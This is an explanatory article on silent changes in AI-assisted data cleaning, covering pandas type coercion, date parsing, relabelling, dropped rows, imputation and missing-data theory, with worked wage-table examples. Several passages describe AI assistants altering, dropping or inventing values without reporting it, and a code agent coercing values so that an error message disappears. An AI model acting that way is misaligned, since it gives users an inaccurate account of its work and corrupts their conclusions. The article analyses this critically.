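# Silent imputation, row dropping and partial data invention in AI-assisted data cleaning

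## What data cleaning changes and when a change is silent

Data cleaning means parsing, correcting, removing, filling and relabelling entries in a raw table so that someone can analyse it. Survey returns, hospital records and payroll exports rarely arrive in a form that statistical software can use. Dates may be written as words in some rows and digits in others, some fields are empty, and a stray currency sign turns a number into text. Analysts used to fix these problems by hand or with their own scripts. Many now use an AI assistant that runs on a language model, a program that produces prose and computer code after training on very large amounts of text. The user uploads a file and asks for a clean version or just an answer. The assistant may convert, remove or fill entries in ways that change an average or a comparison between groups, and its reply may not mention these changes.

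*Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted cleaning into standardisation (putting entries into one format), error processing (finding and repairing wrong values) and imputation (filling a missing value with an estimate). In some systems the model writes the new values directly, as text, and in others it writes a program that makes the changes. A code agent is a language model that also runs the code it writes on the data and reads the output before deciding what to do next.

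Human oversight of data cleaning varies widely. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where no person takes part. At level 1, a person checks what the system returns. At level 2, the system reads data and runs tools within a pipeline that a person designed. At level 3, the system also plans the pipeline, and a person supervises. A level 3 supervisor who does not reread the code depends on the system's account of what it did to the data.

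### What a cleaning request leaves open

The request "Clean this file and give me the average" has more than one right outcome because it doesn't say what a clean file should look like. Zhou and colleagues formally define standardisation as taking a dataset D and a set of consistency criteria C, and returning a new dataset that satisfies C. Most users who upload a file supply D but little or nothing of C, so the assistant has to choose the criteria. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. Turning "7th April 2021" into "20210407", for example, loses nothing. But "03/04/2021" is a day in April to a British reader and a day in March to an American one, and if no entry in the column has a day above 12, the assistant can't tell from the column alone which is meant.

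Correcting errors of substance takes more judgement than correcting formats. *Data Cleaning* (Van den Broeck, Cunningham and colleagues, 2005), written for medical researchers, describes the work as repeated cycles of screening for odd values, diagnosing them and editing them. Diagnosis is the hard part because an odd value may be an error, a true extreme, or a normal value that the analyst was wrong to find odd, and some values stay suspect without explanation. In the paper's example, a child's weight-for-age lies six standard deviations below the norm. Someone may have written down the wrong weight or age, or the child may be extremely malnourished.

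To find out, a researcher can go back to an earlier stage of the records, check whether the child's other nutritional measurements are also very low, or ask the person who took the measurement and perhaps repeat it. An assistant with only the uploaded table can usually do no more than compare columns.

The next step is to correct the value, delete it or leave it unchanged. Van den Broeck and colleagues give one firm rule, that an impossible value should never be left unchanged. They report advice to always keep true extreme values, but add that researchers make many exceptions in practice. The rest of their guidance depends on the study, because a single outlier affects a small sample more and some statistical methods tolerate missing and extreme values better than others. Screening often misses errors that fall within the expected range.

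Neither an AI assistant nor a human analyst can clean data by following instructions alone. Both must use judgement, and it would be unreasonable to object to that. But users can reasonably ask to see the judgements that affect the answer, and human analysts have set a poor example here. Van den Broeck and colleagues observed in 2005 that medical publications rarely mentioned cleaning methods or error rates, and that researchers had long viewed cleaning as suspect and close to manipulation.

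### Four ways to change a table

Most of the edits that matter here take one of four forms.

An assistant may convert types or labels. Type coercion forces the entries in a column into one type, such as numbers, dates or text, and an entry that the software cannot read becomes a blank or a wrong value. Relabelling changes categories, for example by merging "N. Ireland" and "Northern Ireland" into one group or by assigning each free-text job title to an occupation.

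An AI assistant may drop rows, usually because they lack a value in a column the analysis uses. Analyzing only the rows with no missing values in the columns used is called complete-case analysis, or listwise deletion. Assistants also remove rows as duplicates or outliers.

Data cleaning may fill gaps by a rule, such as putting the column's median into every empty cell or copying down the value from the row above. Anyone who has the raw table and the rule can recompute these values exactly.

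The language model may also write in values itself. If asked to complete a table of companies, it may generate a founding year or a headcount. The value might be right, since the model's training text may well have contained it. But there is no formula to rerun, and a value from the training text looks the same in the table as a guess.

These changes tend to come in sequence. A conversion leaves blanks, and the assistant may then delete the affected rows or fill the blanks in. Zhu and colleagues say that errors in data work are rarely isolated, as when a misread column leads to flawed preparation, then to a misleading analysis, then to a bad decision. Errors can also start with placeholder values such as -1 or 9999, which mean "not recorded" but look like data. An assistant that leaves them unchanged can do as much damage as one that edits too freely.

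### Request, result, report

Whether an edit is harmless depends on whether it was within the request, whether it could alter the result, and whether the assistant reported it. A change to the data is silent if it could affect the result and the assistant does not report it where the user would see it, even if the user asked for the change and it was correct.

A change can be silent even when it falls within the user's request. A user who writes "handle the missing values" has authorised some treatment of the gaps but does not yet know which one, so a median fill is silent if the assistant does not mention it. If an assistant that was only asked to draw a chart removes five "outliers" and says so in the first line of its reply, the change oversteps the request but is not silent, and the user can object at once.

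Whether a change could alter the result depends on what the user wants to know. Trimming spaces from a column of free comments cannot change an average wage, but trimming them from a column of region names can change how many regions the software counts. The test is whether a change could alter the result because nobody knows whether it did until someone has computed the answer both ways. Changes that could not alter the result can go unreported, since a reply that listed every trimmed space would make an important deletion hard to notice.

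A change counts as reported only if the report reaches the person concerned. A line in a script is enough for a programmer who reviews the script, but not for a manager who reads the paragraph under the chart. The reader also learns little from a phrase like "I cleaned the wage column", which leaves out what changed, in how many rows and by what rule.

A change can be correct and still be silent. Van den Broeck and colleagues mention records in which someone entered infants' length as head circumference and vice versa. Suppose an assistant makes the obvious correction, swapping the values back, and does not report it. The analysis comes out right, but the clinic never learns that its staff or its form produces this error, and next month's file may go to someone who does not catch it. The user also has no chance to notice if the same assistant later makes a wrong swap.

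A change can be fully reported and still wrong. Multiple imputation is a respected method that fills each gap many times with plausible values, analyses each completed table and combines the results. *Multiple imputation for an incomplete covariate that is a ratio* compares several versions of it on EPIC-Norfolk, a British health study in which 9% of participants lacked a cholesterol ratio. The versions that filled in the ratio directly gave similar estimates, close to the complete-case result. The standard form of an alternative, which fills in the two cholesterol measurements and then computes the ratio, gave an estimate much closer to no effect. Because the methods were disclosed, the researchers could compare them and identify the one that performed badly.

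Most reported choices are less clear-cut than that. *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* lists its assumptions: it counts patients with no smoking status as non-smokers and those with no recorded ethnicity as white, replaces a missing deprivation score with the median, and takes no entry for diabetes to mean no diabetes. Readers may well doubt some of these assumptions, and they can do so because the paper reports them. *Predicting the risk of emergency admission with machine learning* goes further. It imputed body mass index and alcohol intake (each missing for 29% of patients) and smoking status (17%), warned that the gaps were not random and that imputation therefore risked bias, and ran its models with and without the imputed values. The comparison between models hardly changed.

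*Data management for prospective research studies using SAS software* describes a study in which staff corrected paper forms by drawing a single line through the wrong value, so that it stayed legible, and writing the right one beside it with their initials and the date. A silent change leaves no such marks, so the corrected cell looks like every other cell in the table.

### How this differs from inventing a dataset

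In wholesale fabrication, the assistant replaces the user's dataset with an invented one. For example, an assistant that cannot open a file may generate a plausible table and analyse that instead. A single comparison of the two tables should reveal the fabrication, because the rows do not match.

Silent changes differ from wholesale invention because the user's file is still there, and most of its cells may be untouched. The columns have the right names, and any row picked at random may match the source. The cleaned table differs from the source only in places, so the changes are harder to notice. They are also harder to judge, because some of them are exactly what a careful analyst would have done. Partial invention falls between the two, since the records are real but a few dozen values come from the model.

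US rules on research misconduct provide useful terms for the difference. The Department of Health and Human Services published its revised regulation in the Federal Register (2024). It covers biomedical and behavioural research supported by the Public Health Service, including applications for that support, and institutions must follow it for allegations received on or after 1 January 2026. The regulation defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification includes "changing or omitting data or results" so that the research record does not accurately describe the work.

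An invented dataset is a plain case of the conduct that the word fabrication describes, and so, cell by cell, is a made-up value that someone presents as an observation. Dropped rows and altered labels belong under falsification, if anywhere. The condition about accurate representation does most of the work there. Two researchers may delete the same 40 rows; if one of them states it with the reason and the other presents the remainder as the full sample, only the second has misrepresented the research. Nor is the cleaned table outside the rule's reach. As the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) sets out, the research record can include processed data as well as raw data. (The Office oversees misconduct cases in this area of research.)

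Besides the act itself, a finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, proof by a preponderance of the evidence, and a person who acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. These requirements come from the version of the regulation in force in August 2026, as reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations). Honest error and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) explains that people act knowingly when they are aware of the act, and recklessly when they go ahead with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Departing from accepted practice does not by itself show recklessness. A failure to take due care shows recklessness only if the person knew of the risk in the particular circumstances.

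A researcher who publishes a figure affected by a deletion they never saw has probably not acted knowingly. Whether they acted recklessly depends on what they knew about the tool and about that piece of work, and a general awareness that AI assistants make mistakes may not be enough. The regulation's test of a culpable state of mind concerns people. "Fabrication" and "falsification" are useful here to describe what happened to the data, but they do not imply that a language model intended to deceive anyone.

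### Why a value is missing

Dropping rows and filling gaps both depend on an assumption about why the data are missing. The standard terms go back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the data to go missing and still draw correct conclusions.

Let y be the complete table, including the values that nobody recorded, and let m be the pattern of which cells are present and which are empty. Let g(m | y) be the probability of that pattern given that table. For two complete tables, y and y*, we can then compare g(m | y) with g(m | y*).

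- Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if g(m | y) = g(m | y*) for every pattern and any two tables. The chance of a gap has nothing to do with the data.
- Data are missing at random (MAR) if g(m | y) = g(m | y*) whenever the two tables agree in all the cells that the pattern leaves visible. The chance of a gap may depend on what the analyst can see, but given that, it does not depend on the hidden values.
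- Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if even this fails, so that the chance of a gap depends on the unseen values themselves.

The wording of these conditions follows *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* by Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), who found that the literature had used the terms inconsistently. Rubin's MAR condition concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later writers require it of every pattern that could have occurred. In 1976 he did not use the term MCAR but wrote of data that are "observed at random", a condition that together with his MAR condition gives MCAR for the pattern that occurred. In ordinary speech "at random" suggests MCAR, and teaching material in the University of Melbourne's *Missing data* warns that the term MAR misleads anyone who meets it without context.

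A lecture in the University of Groningen's *Missing data* (2018) illustrates each with clinic visits. Patients have their blood pressure taken in January and should come back in February. If some stay away in February because of bad weather, their missing readings are MCAR. If the patients who stay away are those whose pressure was not high in January, the missing readings are MAR, because the January readings account for the gaps. If the clinic records only February readings that are too high, the missing ones are MNAR, because each was left out on the basis of its value.

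In all three cases, values are missing from the February column. The visible data can sometimes rule out MCAR, for instance if the gaps cluster among patients with low January readings. But an analyst cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR without further assumptions, because the evidence would lie in the missing values. The analyst needs to know how the data came about, and plausible explanations can mislead. Teaching notes from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) give the example of a patient who drops out of a psychiatric trial after "falling" under a bus. The death looks like chance but may reflect a poor response to treatment. Routine records have the same problem. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* points out that staff in British general practice typically record a patient's risk factors only when the patient visits.

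In *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, van Buuren warns that most simple fixes for missing data work only when values are missing completely at random (MCAR), an assumption he considers often unrealistic. An assistant that applies such a fix has in effect assumed MCAR on the user's behalf. Leaving that choice unreported can do harm, because the user may be the only one who knows why the cells are empty.

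### A wage table as a running example

The examples below use a small invented dataset to compare the different kinds of change. It holds the hourly wages, in euros, of 1,000 workers in two regions, North and South, with one row per worker and a column each for region and wage. The file lists all the North workers before the South workers.

| Region | How the wage is typed | Workers | Mean hourly wage |
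|---|---|---|---|
| North | plain number | 500 | 30 |
| South | plain number | 300 | 16 |
| South | in the style "€26,00" | 200 | 26 |

The 200 entries in the last line have a euro sign in front and a comma as the decimal mark, as is usual in much of continental Europe. They might come from one employer that pays more than nearby employers and exports its payroll in its own format. A person reading the file would recognise them as ordinary wages.

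The South mean is (300 × 16 + 200 × 26) / 500 = 20. The overall mean is (500 × 30 + 500 × 20) / 1,000 = 25, and the gap between the regions is 30 − 20 = 10. The raw file has a correct wage for every worker, so these are the true answers against which to measure any cleaned version.

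## Type conversion and category labels

A program loads the 200 South wages typed in the style "€26,00" as text, and code must convert them to numbers before it can compute a mean. Code agents commonly do this with pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Its functions have default settings, and a user who asked for an average in plain English never sees which ones applied.

### From text to numbers

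The pandas function `read_csv` loads the file and infers a type for each column. Because 200 of the wage entries are not plain numbers, it stores the whole column as text instead of numbers. The 800 ordinary wages become text too, but no values are missing at this stage.

This assumes that the file has quotation marks around any entry containing a comma. Without them, the comma would split "€26,00" into two fields, giving the row one field too many. By default, pandas stops with an error at such a row. A script that sets `on_bad_lines="skip"` discards the row without a warning.

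Text can't be averaged, so the next step is usually to convert it with the function `to_numeric`. By default, this function too stops with an error at any entry it can't read as a number. With the setting `errors="coerce"`, pandas instead replaces every unreadable entry with NaN ("not a number"), its marker for a blank. In an example from the pandas documentation, a column holding "apple", "1.0", "2" and −3 becomes a blank followed by three numbers.

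Coercion leaves 800 numbers and 200 blanks in the wage column, without raising an error or reporting how many values were lost. Later calculations run because the column is now numeric. For a code agent that has just read an error message, adding the coercion setting is the shortest way to make the message go away.

Blanking "apple" in a column of numbers is reasonable, but the blanked wages were legible, and all of them belonged to the better-paid workers in the South. In Rubin's terms, the conversion turned a complete column into one with values missing not at random. The effect on the South mean depends on whether the script then drops those rows or fills them.

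Another quick repair is to delete the euro sign and the comma, which turns 26,00 into 2600. The South mean becomes (300 × 16 + 200 × 2,600) / 500 = 1,049.6 euros an hour, which any reader will notice. Coercion does more harm in practice because its result looks plausible. However, even the 2600s would go unnoticed in a median, because they are the 200 highest of the South's 500 wages and the middle of the list falls among the 300 that are still correct.

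The correct treatment is to remove the euro sign and replace the comma with a decimal point in those 200 entries only. This recovers every value and the true means.

| Treatment of "€26,00" | Stored value | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| `to_numeric` with default settings | none | the script stops with an error |
| `to_numeric` with `errors="coerce"` | blank | a plausible mean |
| delete the euro sign and the comma | 2600 | a South mean of 1,049.6 |
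| delete the sign, turn the comma into a point | 26.00 | the true South mean, 20 |

No single setting would have safely converted the whole column. The `read_csv` documentation suggests `decimal=","` for European data, but with that option a plain wage such as "16.50" would no longer be read as a number. The rule that works for "€26,00" doesn't generalize either, because "€1,250" means €1.25 in one convention and €1,250 in the other, and only someone who knows the column can say which is sensible.

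*QUIETT* (Najpande, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for tidying tables before they are queried, gives a harder case: a column that mixes "$1.2M", "EUR 850K" and "1,500,000". Code that keeps only the digits and the decimal point discards both the currency and the scale. If a conversion step that relies on model-written code fails its check, the QUIETT system asks the model again, up to twice. If the step still fails, the system keeps the column's original values instead of coercing them, and continues. This leaves the column untidy but preserves its information.

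### Codes that only look like numbers

A successful conversion can also damage data. Some US zip codes and many account numbers start with zeros, but because a column of them looks numeric, pandas by default converts "02139" to 2139. The shortened zip code then doesn't match tables that list it in full, so looking up its county, for example, returns a blank.

A recent pandas release widened the problem slightly. Until then, a script could keep leading zeros by reading the column as "category", the pandas type for labels. According to pandas' *What's new in 3.1.0* (2026), two of the library's three file-reading engines, including the default one, now infer numbers for such columns too, as the third already did, so an unchanged script can produce different labels after an update. The notes single out zip codes and account numbers and recommend reading those columns as text first.

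The best-known case of this kind is older than AI assistants. Microsoft Excel reads the gene names SEPT2 and MARCH1 as dates, 2 September and 1 March, and stores the date in place of the text. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reports errors of this type in about 20% of genomics papers with supplementary Excel gene lists. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) repeats the search on a broader set of articles and reports errors in about 31%. The samples differ, so the two figures don't measure a trend, but the problem persisted after five years of publicity. The committee that names human genes had meanwhile renamed the genes to avoid these conversions, and SEPT2 is now SEPTIN2.

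The researchers in those papers had good reason to care about their gene names, but three dates in a list of several thousand genes are easy to miss when someone checks only the first screen.

### Day, month and year

`to_datetime`, the pandas function for dates, has the same error settings as `to_numeric`. By default it stops at an unreadable entry, and with `errors="coerce"` it leaves a blank called NaT ("not a time"). It also reads ambiguous dates as month first by default, so "03/04/2021" becomes 4 March. A script can set day first instead, but the documentation warns that this setting is a preference, not a strict rule.

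Older versions of pandas could switch date formats partway down a column without warning. They read "12-01-2000" as 1 December and the next entry, "13-01-2000", as 13 January, because there is no 13th month. Gorelli (2022) proposed using one format per column in *PDEP-4*, which pandas has since adopted. Unless the script specifies a format, pandas now infers one from the first non-blank entry and applies it to the rest of the column.

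That makes the mistake much easier to catch, provided the script doesn't suppress the error. For example, a British file might have one row for each day of 2021, starting with "01/01/2021". pandas infers that the month comes first. Only the first 12 days of each month fit that format, so 144 dates match, 221 don't, and the default setting stops with an error. With coercion, the script continues and leaves those 221 dates blank. Of the remaining 144, only 12 are right (1 January, 2 February and so on), and the other 132 have day and month swapped.

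If someone had sorted the same file with the latest date first, the first entry would have been "31/12/2021", and pandas would have inferred day first and read all 365 dates correctly. Whether pandas reads most of the dates correctly therefore depends on the order of the rows, which should have no bearing on what a date means.

A script can also set the format to "mixed", which returns to inferring each entry's format separately. The pandas documentation calls this risky. On the British file, it leaves no blanks but produces 132 wrong dates, which are harder to spot than 221 blanks. These errors carry over into later calculations. A patient admitted on "03/04/2021" and discharged on "05/04/2021" stayed two days, but reading the month first turns this into a 61-day stay, from 4 March to 4 May.

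Pandas handles some conversions more safely. If a user sets `read_csv` to parse a column as dates and it finds an entry it cannot handle, it returns the whole column unchanged, as text. The developers have also been replacing silent misreadings with errors. Until version 3.1.0, pandas dropped the "PM" from the string "3:25:00 PM" and converted it to a duration of three hours and some minutes, but it now raises an error. Such an error only helps if the person or agent who gets it checks the data for the cause.

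### Blanks that aren't blank, and values that are

Before any conversion, `read_csv` treats empty fields and certain strings as missing. The full list of strings in the documentation for an earlier version of pandas includes "NA", "N/A", "n/a", "NULL", "NaN" and "None".

By default, pandas reads some real answers as missing values. Examples are "None", which a person without allergies may write under "Known allergies", and "NA", the international country code for Namibia. Declaring the column as text does not prevent this, because pandas still checks for missing values. The script has to turn off the default list of missing-value strings with `keep_default_na=False`, and its author will only think to do that if they know the column holds such answers.

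The opposite mistake is to treat a placeholder for a missing value as real data. Neither −1 nor 9999 is on the list, and neither causes an error in `to_numeric`, since both are valid numbers. Suppose the payroll office had not recorded the wages of 50 North workers and had entered 9999 for each, while the other 450 still averaged 30. The North mean would be (450 × 30 + 50 × 9,999) / 500 = 1,026.9, which is obviously wrong. If the office had entered −1 instead, the mean would be (450 × 30 − 50) / 500 = 26.9, which is a plausible wage. The gap between the regions would shrink from 10 to 6.9, and nothing in the output would look odd.

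`read_csv` accepts extra missing-value codes for each column, so −1 can be treated as missing in a wage column but kept as a real value in a column of winter temperatures. But someone has to supply the codes, which are often in a separate document or known only to the person who built the form. Najpande and colleagues mention tables that use the symbols "†" or "-" for missing values. Coercion handles these correctly, but only because it blanks everything it can't read.

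Placeholders are hardest to recognise when they would also be normal measurements. In *Seasonal Initiation of Hemodialysis*, Tanburoğlu, Günay and colleagues (2026) studied 319 patients who started dialysis at a hospital in Adana, Türkiye. For patients who survived, the follow-up column holds a nominal 12 months (22 in one case), not the time until anyone last saw the patient. Nothing in the column distinguishes a nominal 12 from a measured one, so an analyst could take the entries at face value and draw a survival curve, which normally uses each patient's actual time under observation. The paper omits the curve, explaining that it would only reproduce the crude one-year proportions.

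### Changing categories

Errors in category labels are less likely to be flagged than errors in numbers, because almost any text is a valid label. For example, changing "Northern Ireland" to "Ireland" doesn't raise an error.

Merging spelling variants is the least risky kind of relabelling and is usually necessary. Code that trims spaces and ignores capitals can safely merge "North" and "north ". Merging labels by similarity or meaning requires judgement. "Permanent" and "perm." are surely the same type of contract, but "permanent (probation)" may need to stay separate if the user wants to know how many people the firm could dismiss next month.

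Collapsing rare categories into "Other" is also common, since small groups give unstable estimates and clutter a chart. The combined group may not resemble any of its members. If 20 apprentices earn 8 euros an hour and 20 consultants earn 60, "Other" has 40 people and an average wage of 34 that none of them earns. Broad labels can also mislead when the name covers more than the category contains. In the dialysis study's statistical models, "cardiovascular disease" means coronary artery disease, valvular heart disease or both. Tanburoğlu and colleagues state this definition, which few readers would have guessed. Heart failure, which 104 of the 319 patients had, is in a separate column.

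Filling blank entries with the most common label is a form of rule-based imputation for categorical data, and it can distort percentages. Suppose a table of 1,000 employment contracts has 600 marked permanent, 300 marked temporary and 100 left blank. An assistant that recodes the blanks as permanent will report that 70% of contracts are permanent. If the firm tended not to fill in the field for short-term staff, and 80 of the 100 blanks were actually temporary, the true share is 62%, or 620 contracts.

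Epidemiologists describe such errors with two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of true members of a category that carry its label. Specificity is the share of non-members that correctly do not. The share that an analyst observes is then

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

All 620 permanent contracts have the right label, so sensitivity is 1. Of the 380 temporary contracts, 300 have the right label, so specificity is about 0.79. The formula gives 1 × 0.62 + 0.21 × 0.38 = 0.70, the reported figure.

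From the table alone, the true permanent share could be anywhere from 60%, if every blank was temporary, to 70%, if every blank was permanent. Recoding blanks to the most common label always gives the upper end of that range and leaves the range itself unreported.

The formula also shows why a labelling method with high accuracy can still badly misstate the size of a rare category. Suppose 2% of customer messages are threats, and a method labels 95% of threats and 95% of other messages correctly. The share labelled as threats would be 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068, or 6.8%. That is more than three times the true share, and most of the messages in that category would be harmless.

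### When wrong labels shrink a difference and when they create one

Wrong labels affect comparisons between groups differently from single percentages. In the earlier wage table, if a faulty merge gives 10% of each region's workers the other region's label, regardless of what they earn, the group labeled North will have 450 people who average 30 and 50 who average 20, so its mean will be 29. By the same arithmetic, the South mean will be 21. The gap falls from 10 to 8 because each group now includes workers from the other.

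The same thing happens when the groups are right and the outcome has the wrong labels, provided the labels are equally accurate in both groups. Subtracting the formula for one group from the formula for the other leaves

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

If labelling is better than chance, the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the errors weaken a real difference but cannot create one where none exists, except by luck in a particular sample. Analysts sometimes call their estimate conservative for this reason, which is reliably correct only when the errors are equally common in both groups and there are just two categories. With three or more, a middle category can pick up cases from both ends and look more different than it is.

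Errors that are more common in one group can create a false difference between groups. Suppose a second firm also has 1,000 contracts, of which 620 are permanent, but its form makes the field compulsory, so there are no blanks. The second firm reports 62% and the first 70%. Someone will try to explain why the first firm offers better job security, when the gap exists only because the field was optional on its form.

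An assistant can do something similar when it infers missing labels from other data. Suppose the North and the South each have 500 workers, half earning 20 euros and half earning 30. The region is missing for 100 workers in each region, split evenly between the two wages. The assistant has learned elsewhere that wages are higher in the North, so it labels the better-paid workers North and the rest South. The North group now has 400 workers who average 25 euros and 100 who earn 30, for a mean of 26. The South mean is 24. The analysis finds a regional pay gap of 2 euros, which comes entirely from the assistant's assumption that wages are higher in the North.

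Mislabelled control variables have less predictable effects. Analysts often adjust a comparison for age or illness so that differences between the groups in these factors don't distort the result. If the illness column is wrong, the adjustment removes only part of the distortion, and the rest can bias the result in either direction.

### Labels the source never had

In the last kind of relabelling, the assistant adds a category that does not exist in the raw table. It may read free-text comments and add a column called "complaint", or derive "senior" from a job title. The user may have asked for that column, or the assistant may have needed it to answer another question, in which case the user sees only the answer.

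In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models, tested more than 2,000 hypotheses on the results, and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. Labels from the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and labels from small models for about one in two. Wrong conclusions included finding an effect that the human labels did not show, missing one that they did, and getting its direction backwards. More accurate models reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The models are now more than a year old, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to current ones, but the arithmetic above applies to any labeller whose errors differ between groups.

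The researcher's choice of model and prompt can also systematically bias conclusions drawn from labelled data, according to work by Baumann and colleagues cited in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). The paper's own experiment tested whole analyses. AI analysts received the same data and hypothesis, and chose for themselves how to clean the data and construct variables. Changing the model or the framing of the prompt shifted the conclusions, even among runs that passed an audit for valid method. A user who receives one set of labels from one prompt cannot see how much another wording would have changed them.

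Derived labels can be useful if the reader knows where they came from. The dialysis database did not record where doctors had inserted each patient's catheter. At that hospital, inpatients get theirs in the thigh and outpatients in the neck, so Tanburoğlu and colleagues used a recorded hospital stay as a stand-in for the site. They call it a proxy throughout and concede that it cannot rule out an effect of the true site. Their paper also describes an indicator of catheter exchange due to dysfunction, derived during data cleaning, that turned out to be identical to the column for dysfunction itself. A reader of the cleaned table might have taken one column as confirmation of the other.

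### A published case with two coding errors

That study is also an unusually candid account of cleaning data with an AI assistant. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to help clean and check the raw data, run the statistical tests and make the tables and figures. While revising the paper, they checked every variable's coding against the source dataset and found two errors in the originally reported multivariable analysis, one in the cardiovascular variable and one in the handling of patients whose complication status was unknown. They reproduced the original estimates exactly before correcting both errors.

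The paper does not attribute either error to Claude. People make both kinds of mistake without AI, and the database itself contained errors. Three patients had a code for catheter dysfunction that the authors removed after review.

The complication column was blank or said "unknown" for 5 of the 319 patients. The corrected analysis excludes them, which leaves 161 of 314 patients, or 51.3%, with an early complication. Counting all five as free of complications would have given 50.5%, and counting all five as having one would have given 52.0%, so this error could hardly have changed the overall percentage. The cardiovascular variable is harder to assess from the outside, because it served as a control in the models and covers more than half of the patients.

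Small changes in labels mattered more for the study's main comparison. Among patients with a catheter, 22 of 70 who started dialysis in spring had catheter dysfunction, against 13 of 79 in summer (p = 0.035). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the seasons had no real difference in risk, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. The authors then assigned seasons by another reasonable rule, using the middle of the 30 days in which they counted complications instead of the first day. This moved a few patients to a different season, changing the counts to 20 of 70 and 13 of 77 and raising the p-value to 0.114. The authors report both versions and describe the spring finding as only a hypothesis for further research.

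## Dropped rows

After coercion, the wage column holds 800 numbers and 200 blanks, and the easiest way to compute an average is to leave the blanks out. A script may do this in a separate line, which anyone reading the code can find. But often a join, a filter or the averaging function itself drops them as a side effect.

### How rows leave an analysis

The table lists the common routes. All but the last describe pandas.

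| Operation | What it leaves out | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|
| `dropna()` | any row with at least one blank | none |
| `read_csv` on malformed lines | nothing by default, because it stops; with "warn" or "skip", the malformed lines | an error by default, a message with "warn", none with "skip" |
| `merge()` | rows whose key has no match in the other table | none |
| a filter such as `wage < 20` | rows with a blank wage | none |
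| `groupby()` | rows with a blank group label | none |
| `mean()` | blank values | none |
| linear regression in R (`lm`) | rows with a blank in any variable of the model | a count in the printed summary |

By default, the pandas function `dropna` deletes every row that has a blank in any column, including columns the analysis never uses. The pandas documentation gives an example with three rows. Alfred lacks a toy and a birth date, Catwoman lacks only a birth date, and Batman has both. After `dropna()`, only Batman is left. The script's author can limit the check to certain columns with `subset`, or delete only rows that are entirely blank with `how="all"`. A blank can also be the correct value. In a staff table with a column for the contract's end date, every permanent employee has a blank there, so `dropna()` leaves only the temporary staff.

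Dropping every row with a missing value can remove more of a table as the number of columns grows. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and 20 columns, each column is missing 3% of its values, and the gaps fall independently. The chance that a row is complete is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54, so `dropna()` would keep roughly 544 rows. An analysis that needs only two of the columns could have kept about 941. If all the gaps fall in the same 30 rows, 970 complete rows remain, but if no two gaps share a row, only 400 do. A quick summary of a dataset usually shows the percentage missing in each column, which is 3% in all three cases.

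Malformed lines disappear earlier, while the file is loading. In a forum question titled *list all pandas parsererror when using pd read csv*, a user who keeps getting errors wants pandas to skip the bad lines and parse the rest. The answer recommends `on_bad_lines="warn"`, which skips them but gives a warning. One of the library's own tests, copied in Gemfury's *test read errors*, has four lines of data, two of which have too many fields. With `on_bad_lines="skip"`, pandas returns a table of two rows.

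In a wage file without quotation marks, "skip" would delete all 200 "€26,00" rows. Comparing row counts before and after cleaning would not reveal this loss if the first count came after loading.

### Joins, filters and groups

A join combines two tables by matching a shared column, called the key. By default, pandas performs an inner join, which keeps only rows whose key appears in both tables. Suppose the wage file also named each worker's employer, and the user asked for average pay by industry. The assistant would join the wages to a register of firms. If the employer that types its wages as "€26,00" were missing from the register, the join would drop its 200 workers, even if the script had converted their wages correctly.

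The tutorial *Validating a merge* points out that an inner join drops the rows an analyst would need to see to find out what went wrong. The pandas option `indicator` adds a column showing whether each row came from one table or both. It is off by default, and in an inner join the column would read "both" in every row. The tutorial therefore recommends using an outer join, which keeps unmatched rows from both tables, and then checking that column. Another option, `validate`, can check that keys are unique but doesn't check that they all have a match.

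Counting rows after a join can fail to reveal dropped rows, because a join can also duplicate rows. In one of the documentation's examples, joining two tables of four rows each produces six rows, because the key "foo" occurs twice in both tables and each "foo" row in one is matched with each "foo" row in the other. A join that drops some workers and duplicates others can therefore return about as many rows as it started with.

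Filters lose rows because a comparison with a blank is neither meaningfully true nor false, but the software has to treat it as one or the other. In an ordinary pandas column of numbers, `wage < 20` and `wage >= 20` are both false for a blank. A script that uses these conditions to split the coerced wage table into low and high earners leaves the blank rows out of both groups, which add up to 800 people. The condition `wage != 0` is true for a blank, so it keeps the row. Pandas 3.1.0 adds a way to filter rows that can stop with an error when the condition contains missing values. This helps with column types that record the result of comparing a blank as unknown, but not with the coerced wages, where the comparison has already turned each blank into "false" before the filter runs.

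When a script computes totals by group, pandas omits every row with a blank group label unless the script sets `dropna=False`. Practical Business Python's *Pandas Groupby Warning* uses a table of $8 million in sales, where some customers in Europe and the US have no segment. Grouping by region and segment with the default setting drops $981,000 of sales, about 12% of the total. Each remaining total is correct for its group, so the error only shows when someone adds them up.

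The developers know about this. In *ENH*, a feature request on the library's issue tracker, tehunter (2025) asked for a warning whenever grouping drops blank labels and the user hasn't chosen a setting. tehunter wrote that even experienced users forget the option or don't realise that their labels have gaps, and that SQL, the standard database language, keeps such rows. A maintainer replied that it would be better to change the default, with a warning during the transition. An earlier formal proposal for that change, in which pandas developers argued that the default can lead to erroneous results, had already stalled. The documentation for version 3 still gives the old default.

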